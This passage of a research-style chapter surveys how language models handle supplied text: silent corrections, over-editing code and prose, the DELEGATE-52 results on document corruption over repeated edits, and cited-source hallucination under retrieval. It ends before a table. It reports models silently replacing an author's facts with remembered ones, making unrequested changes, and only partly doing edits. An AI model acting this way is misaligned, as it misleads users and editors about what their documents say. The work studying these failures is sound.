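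A translation of a witness statement should keep the witness's errors, because they may be evidence. Errors should also stay in when a historian transcribes a letter or a critic summarises a book they think is wrong. Following the supplied text is safer, too, when it is newer than the model. Argentina were the men's football world champions until Spain beat them in the 2026 final, so a model trained before then might "correct" an accurate match report. A model might similarly "correct" a new research finding, since new findings often contradict earlier papers and therefore the training data.

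A warning is better when the user will publish the text or act on it and would want to know about a mistake. The model can leave the statement unchanged and add a separate note explaining why it seems wrong. The experiments above provide little evidence of how well models do this, because most of them score a reply as following either the text or memory. Sun, Bai and Dredze came closest to testing it when they gave models two passages that disagreed and expected them to report both answers. GPT-5.2 scored about 60 out of 100 when the contradiction was plausible and 67 when it was absurd, so it would probably miss many of the subtle errors that an editor most needs to know about.

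Sometimes the user asks the model to correct the facts, and so knows to check its corrections. *CLFEC* (2026) defines such a task for professional Chinese writing, in which a model fixes errors of language and fact with the smallest changes needed. For example, if a patient's complaint contradicts the diagnosis, the model should change only the wrong term and not rewrite the description.

A model makes a silent correction when it changes the supplied text to match its memory without telling the user. In a test by Kochelka and colleagues, an entry dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, and Llama 4 Scout changed this to the true date, 1620, despite an instruction in the prompt to keep every value exactly as given. The summary in the first section that called water odourless also contained a silent correction, because its source stated that water has a smell. Unlike a true addition to a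 summary, a silent correction replaces one of the author's own claims.

For an editor, silent correction is the worst outcome, even when the model is usually right. Suppose ten statements in a manuscript contradict what the model learned, and eight of them are false. If the model copies all ten, the eight errors remain, but they are the author's, and the editor can find them by checking the manuscript in the usual way. If it flags all ten, the editor can check each one with the author. If it silently changes all ten, it corrects eight errors but also replaces two true statements with false ones that the author never wrote. Nobody knows to look for these new errors, and they are likely to seem plausible because they match what most people believe.

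Silent corrections also hide errors in the source. In the invented migraine trial, the report gives an enrolment of 240 when the true figure was 204. If a model remembered 204 from the trial's registration and used it in a summary, the summary would be correct, but the report would still be wrong, and the editor wouldn't be prompted to check its other figures. An editor can find such changes in a revised draft by comparing it word for word with the original. A summary or translation shares too few words with its source for that, so someone has to check its claims one at a time.

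## Making one requested change and leaving the rest alone

Suppose an editor discovers the swapped digits in the migraine trial and asks a model to change the enrolment from 240 to 204 throughout a longer account of it. The model has to replace the number and update everything that depends on it, such as the percentage of patients who dropped out. It should leave everything else alone, including a dose that happens to be 240 mg. Recent models usually make the requested change, but they often alter unrelated text and can miss the change's consequences elsewhere in the document.

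### Programs with a known smallest repair

Over-editing means changing more of a text than the request requires. It is hard to measure because for most requests nobody knows the smallest adequate change. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, avoided this problem for computer code by planting the errors. They started with 400 short Python functions, each with a working solution and a set of tests. A program made one or two small changes to each solution, such as turning "less than" into "less than or equal to". They kept only the altered versions that failed the tests, so the smallest repair was to undo the program's changes. Half of these repairs involved a single token (here a name, number, operator or punctuation mark in the code), and none touched more than two lines.

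Their main measure compares the size of the model's repair with the size of the known one:

excess edit distance = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

C is the version with the bug, G is the known repair and M is the model's repair. The distance d is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one version into the other, divided by the number of tokens in the longer version. An excess of zero means the model changed as much code as the known repair did, and a positive value means it changed more.

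Suppose a function has 100 tokens and one of them is wrong. The known repair has a distance of 1/100, or 0.01. If a model corrects that token and also adds 25 new ones, its distance is 26/125, or about 0.21, and its excess is about 0.20. That is close to the average excess of 0.195 that Zhu and colleagues found across 50 model settings, counting only repairs that passed the tests.

Some repairs were much larger. One function had an off-by-one boundary, and correcting one line was enough to pass all five tests. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60. The new code checked the inputs, converted data types, handled missing values and resampled a curve, none of which the tests required. Zhu and colleagues gave the same function to 20 models, five times each. Among the models that passed every time, the median repair ranged from 2 to 60 inserted lines. Some of the extra code might be useful,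 but a programmer who asked for one bug fix would have to read all of it to find out.

### One instruction to preserve the original

In the basic version of the experiment, the user's request ended by asking the model to fix and complete the function. In the other version, Zhu and colleagues added "but keep as much of the original code as possible". The table shows results for six models, each in a version that reasons before answering.

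| Model | Passed, basic request | Passed, with instruction | Excess, basic request | Excess, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.2% | 93.0% | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Grok 4.3 | 86.3% | 87.8% | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 87.7% | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.3% | 83.3% | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76.3% | 77.0% | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 81.0% | 0.39 | 0.23 |

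The added words reduced the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131. For the example 100-token function, that would mean adding about 15 unnecessary tokens instead of 25. The excess fell in all 50 settings. The pass rate rose in 40 of them, and the average across all 50 rose by 2.3 percentage points. Developers have released newer models since, so the ranking may have changed.

A smaller edit has fewer chances to break something, which may be why more repairs passed. The test also favours small edits, since every bug is a small departure from a working program. If a program had a deeper fault, the same instruction might discourage a necessary rewrite.

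### What the extra changes do

Over-editing doesn't seem to mean that models are struggling with a hard bug. Among the bug types that caused the most over-editing, models were best at repairing errors in which a program took the wrong stretch of a list. They repaired 87% of these, but the repairs also had the largest average excess, 0.35.

Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 classify the 530 successful repairs with the largest excess, from five models. About 64% added checks or fallbacks, and 63% reworked how the function processed its data. More worryingly, 35% changed what the function produced or what else it did. In one of these, the original program wrote each measurement of processor use to a file as a separate line, but GPT-5.5's repair collected them into a single list. The repair passed the tests, but a program that read the file line by line would probably stop working.

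The measure of excess agrees well with human judgement. Three programmers compared 100 pairs of successful repairs without knowing which models had written them. When a majority had a preference, they found the repair with the smaller excess easier to review in 95% of cases and more faithful to the original in 97%. But a large excess isn't always a fault. One person examined 100 successful repairs with a large excess, found unnecessary changes in 79 and a valid alternative repair in 17, and could not decide about the other four.

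### Reasoning, size and training

Letting a model reason before it answers has mixed effects. With the basic request, reasoning slightly reduced the excess for most of the models that Zhu and colleagues compared, but GPT-5.5 added more complicated code when it reasoned. With the instruction to preserve the original, reasoning helped Grok 4.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 keep their edits small, but it made DeepSeek V3.2's edits larger. Larger models weren't consistently better either. In one family of open-weight models, the pass rate generally rose with size, but the excess rose from 0.108 in the version with 14 billion weights to 0.127 in the version with 32 billion.

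Training can reduce over-editing more directly. Zhu and colleagues first trained a small model, Qwen3 4B, to imitate the known repairs. It then repaired 93% of new programs with the kinds of bug it had seen in training, but only 46% of programs with other kinds. Its score on a general coding test also fell, from 32.6% to 17.7%.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and learns from a score for each, worked better. A failed repair scored −0.2, and a successful one scored 0.1 minus its excess, so a repair that passed the tests but had an excess above 0.3 scored lower than one that failed. The trained model repaired 78% of the programs with unfamiliar kinds of bug, with an average excess of 0.05, compared with 0.19 when the score rewarded only passing the tests. It also kept its general coding ability. Its tendency to make small edits carried over to real bugs in Java,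 another programming language, although models of this size could repair few of them.

### Grammar corrections and light edits of prose

Edits to prose can't be checked by running tests, and two editors may disagree about whether a sentence needs changing at all. The closest equivalent to a planted bug is a mistake that an annotator has corrected in a language learner's essay. In *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, Karpo and Chernodub (2026) tested seven models on such essays. They measured precision, the share of a model's changes that match the annotators' corrections, and recall, the share of the annotators' corrections that the model makes.

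When Claude Opus 4.6 was asked simply to fix the errors, it had a precision of 58% and recall of 51%. When it was told to make minimal edits and not to paraphrase, its precision rose to 70% but its recall fell to 31%. Recall fell for every model, by 6 to 22 percentage points. These figures somewhat understate the models' performance, because a valid correction counts as wrong if the annotators chose a different one.

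The instruction to preserve the text therefore led models to miss more errors in prose, but not in code. The code prompts described what each function should do, which helps to separate a bug from the programmer's style. An odd preposition in an essay could be a mistake or a choice, and a cautious model leaves it alone. Whether that caution is worth the missed errors depends on the user. Grammar benchmarks usually give more weight to precision because a wrong change is considered worse than a missed error, as *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) explains.

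More elaborate methods reduce over-correction further. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 82% precision on a separate set of essays when given 15 sentences per request and a prompt that Karpo and Chernodub had refined over many trials, compared with 53% when given one sentence per request and a simple prompt. Putting more sentences in one request made models leave more of them unchanged, possibly because the model's attention was divided among them. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) instead has one model correct the same text several times and keeps only the edits that enough of the versions share.

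An unnecessary correction can also change what the author meant. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three small models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT. One student argued that the perks did not outweigh the cons, so perhaps America was not ready for the cars. Asked to correct only the grammar, Claude Haiku reversed the claim, writing that the *drawbacks* did not outweigh the *benefits*. It also removed "perhaps" and added that America would be ready once it could introduce the cars efficiently.

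Even when instructed to make only minimal edits, the models used 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns. The students' own revisions typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. The models tended to remove first-person pronouns, which often made the essays less personal.

These results are harder to interpret because the prompts also included an expert's comments on each essay. Some comments addressed the essay's content and so conflicted with a request to fix the grammar. The comments can't explain all the changes, since the models increased emotional language even more without them. But the reversed claim is an example that Abdulhai and colleagues chose, and they don't report how often a grammar edit reversed a conclusion. Larger models may also be more careful, although GPT-6 Astra added many unrequested qualifications to scientific paragraphs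 in Liao and colleagues' experiment.

Models therefore tend to over-edit both code and prose, but the figures for one can't be applied to the other. Excess edit distance depends on a known smallest repair, which most prose doesn't have. Bad edits are also harder to notice in an essay, where a reversed claim may still read well, than in code, which a programmer can test.

### Changes that follow from the first one

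A model that alters too little can also damage a document. If an editor renames a section or revises a definition, every passage that relies on it may need to change too. Wang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *LEDGER*, describe a system from Microsoft that keeps a map of these connections, called a dependency graph. Each section, paragraph, figure, table or equation is a point in the graph, and the links between them are of four kinds:

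- explicit references, such as "see Figure 3"
- implicit dependencies, where a passage makes no sense without an earlier one
- containment, such as a paragraph within a section
- similarity of subject

A language model finds the first two kinds. To test for an implicit dependency, it checks whether the later passage would be incomplete or ambiguous without the earlier one. When a user requests an edit, the system finds the passage to be changed and follows its links in both directions. It collects the connected passages, giving priority to explicit references, up to a limit of about 1,500 tokens. The model makes the edit with these passages in its context. The system then checks that references still point to existing text and that terms still match, and updates the graph.

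In one example, a user wants to strengthen a theorem in a paper on hotel pricing. The original theorem limits the loss from a pricing method to an amount that grows slowly with the number of periods, while the new one limits it to a constant. Three later paragraphs cite the theorem by number, and two also refer to it indirectly, in phrases such as "the optimality guarantee". The system finds these references and replaces seven passages, including part of the proof.

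The edit in this example could be consistent and still be wrong. The old proof supported only the weaker result, so the model replaced it with an argument for the stronger one. Checking references and terms doesn't show whether the new argument is valid. If it isn't, the model has spread a false claim through the paper.

Wang and colleagues tested LEDGER with six models on 1,900 editing tasks. Consistency, which covers references, terms and structure, averaged 76%, compared with 56% for the same models without the graph. LEDGER did worst at reorganising documents by moving, merging or splitting sections, where consistency was 54%.

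The comparison is less clear than these figures suggest. Although Wang and colleagues sometimes call the alternative "full-document regeneration", it read the whole document and rewrote only the target section. It couldn't update other sections, so some of LEDGER's advantage may come from being able to change them. The reported token counts are also puzzling. The alternative used an average of 1,822 tokens per edit, but the shortest documents had about 5,000 tokens, so the models could hardly have read them in full.

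A version of LEDGER that kept the other parts of the system but gave the model the whole document instead of selected passages scored 68%. This suggests that selecting the relevant passages adds about eight points and the other parts account for the rest of the gain. The authors also tested their own system on documents they had generated, in which they planted much the same kinds of links as the graph is designed to find. Connections in real documents are less regular, so LEDGER's advantage could well be smaller on them.

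### Rewriting the whole text or replacing parts of it

A model can return an edited document in two ways, which allow different errors. It can write out the whole text again with the change included, or it can issue search-and-replace commands, each giving an exact passage to find and its replacement. An ordinary program then carries out the commands and leaves everything else untouched.

| Error | Rewriting the whole text | Search and replace |
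|---|---|---|
| Rewording or dropping an unrelated sentence | Possible anywhere | Possible only in passages that a command replaces |
| Changing a matching word or number elsewhere | Possible | Possible if the search text occurs more than once |
| Failing to make the change at all | Possible | Also happens if the model misquotes the passage to find |
| Missing a consequence elsewhere | Possible | Possible, especially if the model sees only part of the document |

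In the migraine report, a command to replace every "240" with "204" would also change the 240 mg dose and miss "two hundred and forty". Searching for a longer phrase, such as "enrolled 240 adults", would protect the dose but might miss other mentions of the enrolment. A program can be set to stop if it finds no match or more than one, so these errors are often easy to detect. If a model changes a word by mistake while rewriting 50 pages, nothing signals the error, and someone has to find it with a comparison tool or by reading.

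Rewriting a whole document is risky partly because the model has to copy everything it doesn't mean to change. Suppose it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of miscopying each token, independently of the others. The chance of at least one error in a 10,000-token document is then about 10%. If the model instead issues edit commands totalling 100 tokens, the chance is about 0.1%. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) describes the same effect of length, and suggests that training models to be helpful and concise may also lead them to restructure text they should copy. Errors can accumulate if a model rewrites the same document repeatedly.

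The rate of 1 in 100,000 is invented, and the real rate depends heavily on the text. In *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025), models copied passages from recent research papers perfectly but made mistakes with Lorem Ipsum, the meaningless Latin designers use as filler. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* that GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro often failed to copy long strings of two repeating symbols, or lists of hundreds of measurements that rose and fell in a regular pattern. The models did worse as the text became longer and more repetitive.

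Wen and colleagues suggest that models keep their place partly by matching the last few tokens they wrote with the same tokens in the original, as the induction heads described earlier do. If those tokens occur in several places, the model may continue from the wrong one. Ordinary prose seldom repeats itself so closely, but a contract with many nearly identical clauses might cause this problem.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, asked models to extract clauses from real contracts word for word. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best of the three leading models they tested, reproduced the required text exactly in only 56% of cases, though the task also required choosing the right clause and knowing where it should end. After training on examples of the task, a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, improved from 16% to 96%, so many of the original failures were probably misunderstandings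 of what to extract. But models also made copying errors, as when one wrote "Ipv" instead of "IPv" in a test with random keys.

An error like that could silently corrupt a password or a product code when the model rewrites the whole document. If the model uses a search-and-replace command instead, an error in the search text would usually produce no match, and the program could prompt the model to try again. An error in the replacement text could still corrupt the document, so short replacements are safer than long ones. Search-and-replace commands offer little protection when a user wants a different tone throughout a chapter, because nearly every sentence has to change.

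## Twenty edits in a row in the DELEGATE-52 experiment

An editor who works on a document with a model for a week may make dozens of requests, and each one could damage the text. The damage stays unless somebody notices it, so a model that handles single requests fairly well could still ruin a document over many. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) used their DELEGATE-52 benchmark to test 19 models on 20 edits in a row to real documents from 52 fields. By their measure, the best three models lost about a quarter of the content on average.

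### Splitting a ledger and merging it again

To grade an edit, a tester usually needs a correct version to compare it with. Writing correct versions for thousands of edits would take experts in accounting, crystallography, music notation and many other fields. Laban and colleagues avoided this by pairing every edit with its inverse to form a round trip. One of their documents is an accounting ledger from Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. In the first edit, the model has to split the ledger into a separate file for each expense category. In the second, it has to merge the files into a single ledger in chronological order. If the model does both correctly, the result matches the original, so testers can use the original as the correct version.

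Each instruction goes to the model in a new session. When the model merges the files, it has no access to the original ledger and no sign that it is undoing an earlier edit. An entry lost during the split therefore normally stays missing after the merge, which lowers the score.

In other tasks, the model splits the same ledger by payee, converts the amounts to euros, or rewrites it in another bookkeeping program's format. Some edits would normally destroy information. For example, rearranging a report's sections loses their original order. In such cases, the instructions tell the model to record the original order in a separate file, which it can use for the inverse edit. The researchers ruled out edits that only add text, because a model could undo them by deleting the addition.

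A perfect round trip returns the original document, so another can start from the result. Laban and colleagues chained ten round trips, or 20 edits, and compared the document with the original after each one. Most documents had fewer than ten pairs of edits, so the researchers repeated the pairs in a new order once the model had done them all.

The benchmark has 310 "work environments", about six for each field. Each contains a document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, five to ten pairs of edits, and distractor files. The distractors are 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related material that none of the edits requires. For Hack Club, they include a chart of accounts and the expense reimbursement policy. In the main experiment, the model receives all the files at once and writes out the edited ones in full.

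### Scoring a recipe by its parts

A character-by-character comparison would penalise harmless changes and barely register some serious ones. For each field, the researchers therefore wrote a program that breaks a document into its parts and compares them with the parts of the original. For a recipe, the parts are the ingredients, the steps and the tips:

score = 0.4 × ingredients + 0.4 × steps + 0.2 × tips

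Each of the three terms runs from 0 to 1. Writing 0.2 kg of butter instead of 200 g or listing the ingredients in a different order doesn't lower the score, but changing 200 g to 800 g does. If a model's mistakes reduce the ingredients term to 0.75 and leave the other two at 1, the recipe scores 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.2, or 90%.

A score of 75% therefore doesn't mean that a quarter of the words are wrong or that a quarter of the edits failed, although IT Brew, a news site for IT staff, reported that the leading models corrupted data "about one-quarter of the time".

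Laban and colleagues tested each program by deleting parts of a document and checking that the score fell at least in proportion. They also compared the programs' scores with those of a judge model, GPT-5.4. The rank correlation was 0.63, and only 0.47 when the edited document was about as long as the original. They conclude that the judge misses serious errors. The correlation alone can't show which is right, but the deletion tests give some reason to trust the programs.

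### Scores after one round trip and after ten

The table gives the average scores of seven of the 19 models, as percentages. The last column shows what each model would have scored after 20 edits if every round trip had lost the same share of the remaining content as the first.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Predicted by constant loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 72 |
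| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.2 | 74.9 | 66.0 | 44 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 39 |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 41 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | under 1 |

Across all 19 models, the average loss after 20 edits was about 50%.

GPT-5.4 kept 94.3% in the first round trip. If it had kept 94.3% of what remained in each of the ten, it would have finished with 0.943¹⁰, or about 56%. It finished with 71.5% because its losses shrank from 5.7 points in the first round trip to 0.6 in the last. The model can't have learned to be more careful, since every edit took place in a new session.

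Part of the explanation is that the tasks repeat. In a separate test on 50 documents, GPT-5.4 scored 66.9% after ten round trips with varied edits, but 87.1% when it repeated a single pair of edits ten times. An edit that a model handles badly seems to cause most of the damage the first time. Laban and colleagues suspect that the losses in the main experiment would have been larger with ten different pairs of edits for every document.

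The average also combines documents models handle well with documents they handle badly. Suppose half of the documents never lose anything, while the other half lose 11.4% of their remaining content in every round trip. The average after the first round trip would be 94.3%, the same as GPT-5.4's, but after ten it would be about 65% instead of 56%, because the fragile documents lose less each time as their remaining content shrinks.

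The first round trip is also a poor guide to how models compare later. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were less than half a point apart after two edits and almost 16 points apart after 20.

### A few large failures

Most documents degraded in large drops rather than gradually. Laban and colleagues define a critical failure as a drop of at least 10 points in one round trip. These failures account for 81% of GPT-5.4's total loss, 86% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, and an even higher share for most of the weaker models. In other round trips, the document often came back nearly perfect.

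Over 20 edits, 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs had at least one critical failure, compared with 50% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 55% for GPT-5.4. Judging from the published averages, critical failures lowered the score of each affected Gemini run by about 50 points in total. Gemini's average score of 80.9% therefore describes most of its documents poorly, because the majority never had a large drop and a substantial minority lost about half their score.

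A first round trip without a critical failure is only weak evidence that the rest of the run will go well. About a third of the Gemini runs that began this way had a critical failure later. Stronger models had fewer critical failures and had them later, so a user could come to trust a strong model before it made a serious mistake.

The scoring may exaggerate some of the large drops. If a model leaves out a bracket, the scoring program may be unable to read part of the file, so a small slip could lower the score a lot. The researchers corrected the cases they found during testing but acknowledge that some probably remain. In many fields, though, a file that the usual software can't open is a serious failure.

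### Missing entries and wrong entries

For 38 of the fields, the researchers could count a document's elements, such as the entries in a ledger, and use the count to separate two kinds of loss:

deletion = 1 − coverage

corruption = coverage − score

Coverage is the number of elements in the edited document divided by the number in the original, capped at 1. If a ledger with 100 entries comes back with 90 and scores 70%, deletion accounts for 10 points of the loss, and corruption (entries that are present but wrong) accounts for the other 20.

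Weaker models mostly deleted content, while stronger ones mostly corrupted it. Deletion made up 70% to 73% of the loss for GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% for the two Claude models. The method relies on counts, so it misses deletions when a model drops five entries and invents five others. The researchers also sorted a sample of failures by type, such as lost content, invented content and arithmetic errors. Deletion accounted for 28% of Claude Opus 4.6's failures in that sample and 43% of GPT-4o's. The share was still lower for strong models, but the difference was smaller.

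Corruption is harder to notice than deletion. Shanti Greene, head of data science at the software company AnswerRocket, suggested to IT Brew that companies check the word counts of documents that aren't supposed to change. A word count would reveal that a ledger had lost a third of its entries, but it would miss wrong amounts if all the entries were still there.

### Python and everything else

Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a field if it scores at least 98% after 20 edits. Python was the only field in which most models passed, with 17 of the 19 doing so. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, passed in only 11 of the 52 fields. More than 80% of the combinations of model and field ended with a score of 80% or lower.

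The researchers looked for reasons in nearly 15,000 single round trips by GPT-5.2. The model averaged 97.3% on documents from science and engineering and 89.9% on everyday documents such as recipes. It did better on repetitive, highly structured files than on files with a lot of ordinary prose. Splitting, merging or classifying the contents of a whole document was also harder than making local changes to its wording. Edits that required one kind of operation averaged 94.0%, while those that required five at once averaged 82.6%.

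Most of these associations are weak. Each field also has its own scoring program, so part of the difference between fields could come from how strict the programs are. Training may help explain the Python result, because developers can run a model's code and reward what works, which is much harder to do with a recipe or a short story. The result covers only whether the models preserved existing programs while reorganising them, and a model could do that well and still write poor new code.

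### Longer documents, distractors and a hundred edits

Laban and colleagues varied the conditions for several GPT models. These are the scores for GPT-5.4:

| Condition | After 2 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 94.3 | 71.5 |
| Without distractor files | 94.7 | 77.8 |
| With basic tools | 89.2 | 68.3 |
| 1,000-token documents, no distractors | 97.3 | 91.4 |
| 10,000-token documents, no distractors | 90.1 | 59.9 |

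The distractors made almost no difference at first, but after 20 edits they had lowered GPT-5.4's score by more than six points. Across the four models in this comparison, the final drop ranged from about three points to about eight. A tester who ran a single round trip would probably have concluded that irrelevant files did no harm.

Length mattered more, with the gap between the shortest and longest documents growing from 7 points to more than 31. This test used only five documents, each cut down to six sizes, and the early scores are erratic. After two edits, the 6,000-token versions scored higher than the 1,000-token ones. But by the end, scores fell with every increase in size. Ten thousand tokens is roughly 7,500 English words, and many reports and contracts are longer.

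Another test extended the chain to 100 edits. GPT-5.4 scored 72.9% after the first 20 and 58.7% after all 100, so the first 20 edits did about twice as much damage as the next 80. The losses slowed but never stopped, even though the model was repeating tasks it had already done many times.

### What the score leaves out

The benchmark checks the document only at the end of each round trip. If a model files a restaurant bill under travel when it splits the ledger, it may still merge the files correctly and get a perfect score, even though two of the separate files were wrong. To see whether models were avoiding the work, the researchers had GPT-5.4 review 12,409 individual edits. It found that the models had attempted at least part of the instruction in 94% of the edits, but only part in 17%, which probably made those edits easier to reverse. The scores may therefore overstate the models'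 ability.

The word "corrupt" in the paper's title attracted much attention, and in May 2026 the researchers published a clarification through Microsoft Research. *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* explains that the measure covers damage to a document's meaning but "did not include task completion or user satisfaction". It puts the loss for strong models at 19% to 34% over 20 edits, and at less than 1% on average for Python. It also describes the benchmark as a stress test, and argues that commercial systems can reduce the damage by verifying the model's work and using tools made for a particular field. That is plausible, but the notes contain no experiment showing how much these steps help, and Microsoft sells such systems.

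Nobody inspects the document between edits, either. In an office, somebody would probably notice that half a ledger was missing and go back to an earlier version. Most of the loss comes in sudden drops, so checking after each edit could prevent much more of it than checking once at the end, provided the reviewer can recognise the errors. A reviewer might still miss wrong amounts in a complete ledger.

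Each edit also takes place in a new session, whereas in a long conversation the model could look back at an earlier version and the user could correct mistakes. Laban and colleagues think separate sessions are realistic for work that passes between people or takes several days. They don't expect conversation to solve the problem, because in their earlier research models did worse when instructions arrived over several turns.

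The benchmark excludes edits that nobody can reverse, such as summaries or style improvements, so its results are weak evidence of how well models do those tasks. It also has no human baseline. A person who retyped a whole ledger 20 times would make mistakes too, although few people would edit one that way.

### Would better tools prevent the damage?

Rewriting a whole file can cause copying errors, so Laban and colleagues repeated the test with four GPT models that could read, write and delete files and run Python programs. All four scored lower with these tools, by an average of six points after 20 edits. GPT-5.4 lost three points and GPT-4.1 lost nine. Scores fell even though the tools should have helped with the distractors, since the models saw only the file names and could choose which files to open.

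Philippe Laban told VentureBeat, a technology news site, that models can't yet write reliable programs on the spot for so many kinds of file. When they fail, they return to reading and rewriting the whole file. GPT-5.4 used programs for 45% of its edits and wrote the files out for 49%, while GPT-4.1 used programs for 10%. Laban recommends narrower tools, such as a function that moves entries within a ledger.

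The main public criticism is that the tool set was too basic. A commenter on Hacker News pointed out that it had no command for replacing or inserting a specific passage, as many coding assistants do. On this view, the experiment tested the researchers' software more than the models. The models could have made such edits with a short Python program, but a ready-made command would have been easier to use. Other commenters doubted that it would have mattered. One who builds coding tools was sceptical that targeted replacement is more accurate than a full rewrite, and another had found recent models good at both. Targeted replacement would also help less with many of the benchmark's tasks, such as splitting a ledger or converting its currency, because they affect nearly every entry.

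Two later experiments on single edits suggest that the method matters, but that targeted edits aren't automatically safe. *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML* (2026) covers changes to software configuration files. When rewriting the whole file, Claude Sonnet made the right change and left everything else alone in 97.6% of cases. A smaller model did so in only 2.4%, because it rearranged the rest of the file. When the models listed the lines to remove and add, and a tolerant program applied the list, 14% to 20% of the changes went wrong without any warning. Even at Sonnet's success rate, the chance of getting 20 independent edits all right would be about 62%.

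In *RevGuard*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) had three fairly small models edit scientific documents in LaTeX, a typesetting format. They planted faults and, as a co-author might, changed files while the models were working. The models safely completed 8 of 179 tasks when they replaced whole files, and 46 of 180 when they replaced exact passages. The researchers then added a system that specifies in advance which files the model may change, how many lines it may alter and which passages it must keep, and rejects any edit that breaks these limits. With two versions of this system, the models completed 151 and 161 of the 180 tasks, and none of the planted faults reached the saved documents, compared with 132 when the models replaced exact passages unchecked. Faults are much rarer in ordinary work, so these figures don't predict everyday error rates, but they suggest that checking an edit before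 saving it can matter more than how the model makes it.

Newer models may also have reduced the problem. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 14.7% on DELEGATE-52 after 20 edits, and GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, scored 71.5%. Laban told VentureBeat that if this pace continued, models would soon reach the top of the scale. Published scores for models released since March 2026 are hard to find, as are independent replications. The average loss of 25% therefore applies to the best models of early 2026, and current ones probably lose less.

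## Answers built on documents the system finds itself

In retrieval-augmented generation, the system, rather than the user, chooses the text the model works from, by searching the web or a private collection such as a database of court decisions. In tests, search removes most references to sources that don't exist, but models still attach many claims to real sources that don't support them. Search therefore doesn't eliminate hallucinations, though some companies have advertised that it does.

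### From a question to a citation

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how long the benefit of the drug in the invented migraine trial lasts. Treatment stopped after twelve weeks, so the right answer is that nobody knows what happens after that. The system takes five steps to answer, and any of them can go wrong.

The model starts by turning the question into a search query. A good query includes the drug's name and terms for the length of treatment. If the model leaves out the name and searches for "how long do migraine drugs work", most of the results will be about other drugs.

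A search program then finds and ranks passages. Many programs convert the query and every passage into vectors, lists of numbers that represent what a text is about, and compare them:

similarity = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)

Here q is the vector for the query and p is the vector for a passage. The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts have little in common. A passage with a high score covers a similar subject, but it may still be false, out of date or about the wrong drug. An article about an older drug of the same class could easily score higher than the trial's registration, which is the only document that mentions the twelve weeks.

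Next, the system puts the best passages into the model's prompt, since whole documents are often too long. The program that checks answers in *HalluHard* (2026), a test of answers with citations, is itself a retrieval system. It fetches five candidate sources per search, opens up to two web pages and one PDF, and keeps roughly the 1,500 most relevant words. An excerpt can lose its context. If one begins "The benefit was still present after six months" and leaves out the preceding paragraph, which named the older drug, the model cannot determine which drug the sentence is about.

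The model then writes its answer from the excerpts and from its memory, and the two may conflict. It might write, "Patients who took the drug had three fewer attacks a month, and the benefit lasted six months."

In the last step, the model cites the report of the new drug's trial. The report exists, the link works and the first half of the sentence is correct, but the report contains nothing about six months. A reader who opens it and finds the three fewer attacks may well assume that the report supports the rest of the sentence too. The survey *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) lists this among the difficulties of grading citations, since a source can cover only part of a long sentence.

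### How HalluHard checks a cited claim

The source cited in the migraine answer exists but doesn't support the whole claim. *HalluHard* checks both whether a source exists and whether it supports the claim. Its 950 opening questions cover legal cases, scientific research, medical guidelines and computer programming. One asks how survival analysis, a branch of statistics, deals with patients whose outcomes are unknown. Another asks for five libraries in the programming language Scala that do a particular networking job.

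Each conversation has three turns. The model answers the opening question, and a second model, playing the user, reads the conversation and asks two follow-up questions. The instructions require the model to cite a source wherever its answer relies on one. To limit the cost, the researchers used 100 opening questions from each of the first three fields and checked five claims from each answer, for a total of up to 1,500 claims per field for each model.

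A judge model, GPT-5 mini, searches for the cited source, reads it where possible and gives one verdict on the reference and one on the content. The reference fails if the judge can't find the source or if the citation's details don't match it. For legal cases, a wrong year or page number is enough to fail, so a failed reference may still be to a real case. The content fails if the source contradicts the claim, doesn't mention it or supports only part of it. A claim counts as a hallucination if either the reference or the content fails. Statements in which the tested model expresses doubt don't count.

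Programming answers needed a different method, because the answer itself may define a function that the judge can't find online. For these answers, the judge reads the whole response and fails it if any installation step, import or function call is made up.

Two postgraduate students spent about ten hours checking more than 120 claims from ten of the research answers. They agreed with each other on 92.5% of the content verdicts, and the judge agreed with their joint verdict on 87.9%. That is good for such a difficult task, but the remaining disagreement could shift the published rates by several points. The judge also works from excerpts, so it could miss a supporting sentence deep in a long paper and wrongly fail the claim.

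### What changed when the models could search

The researchers tested two of the models both from memory and with web search. The table gives their hallucination rates, as percentages of claims in the first three fields and of whole responses in programming.

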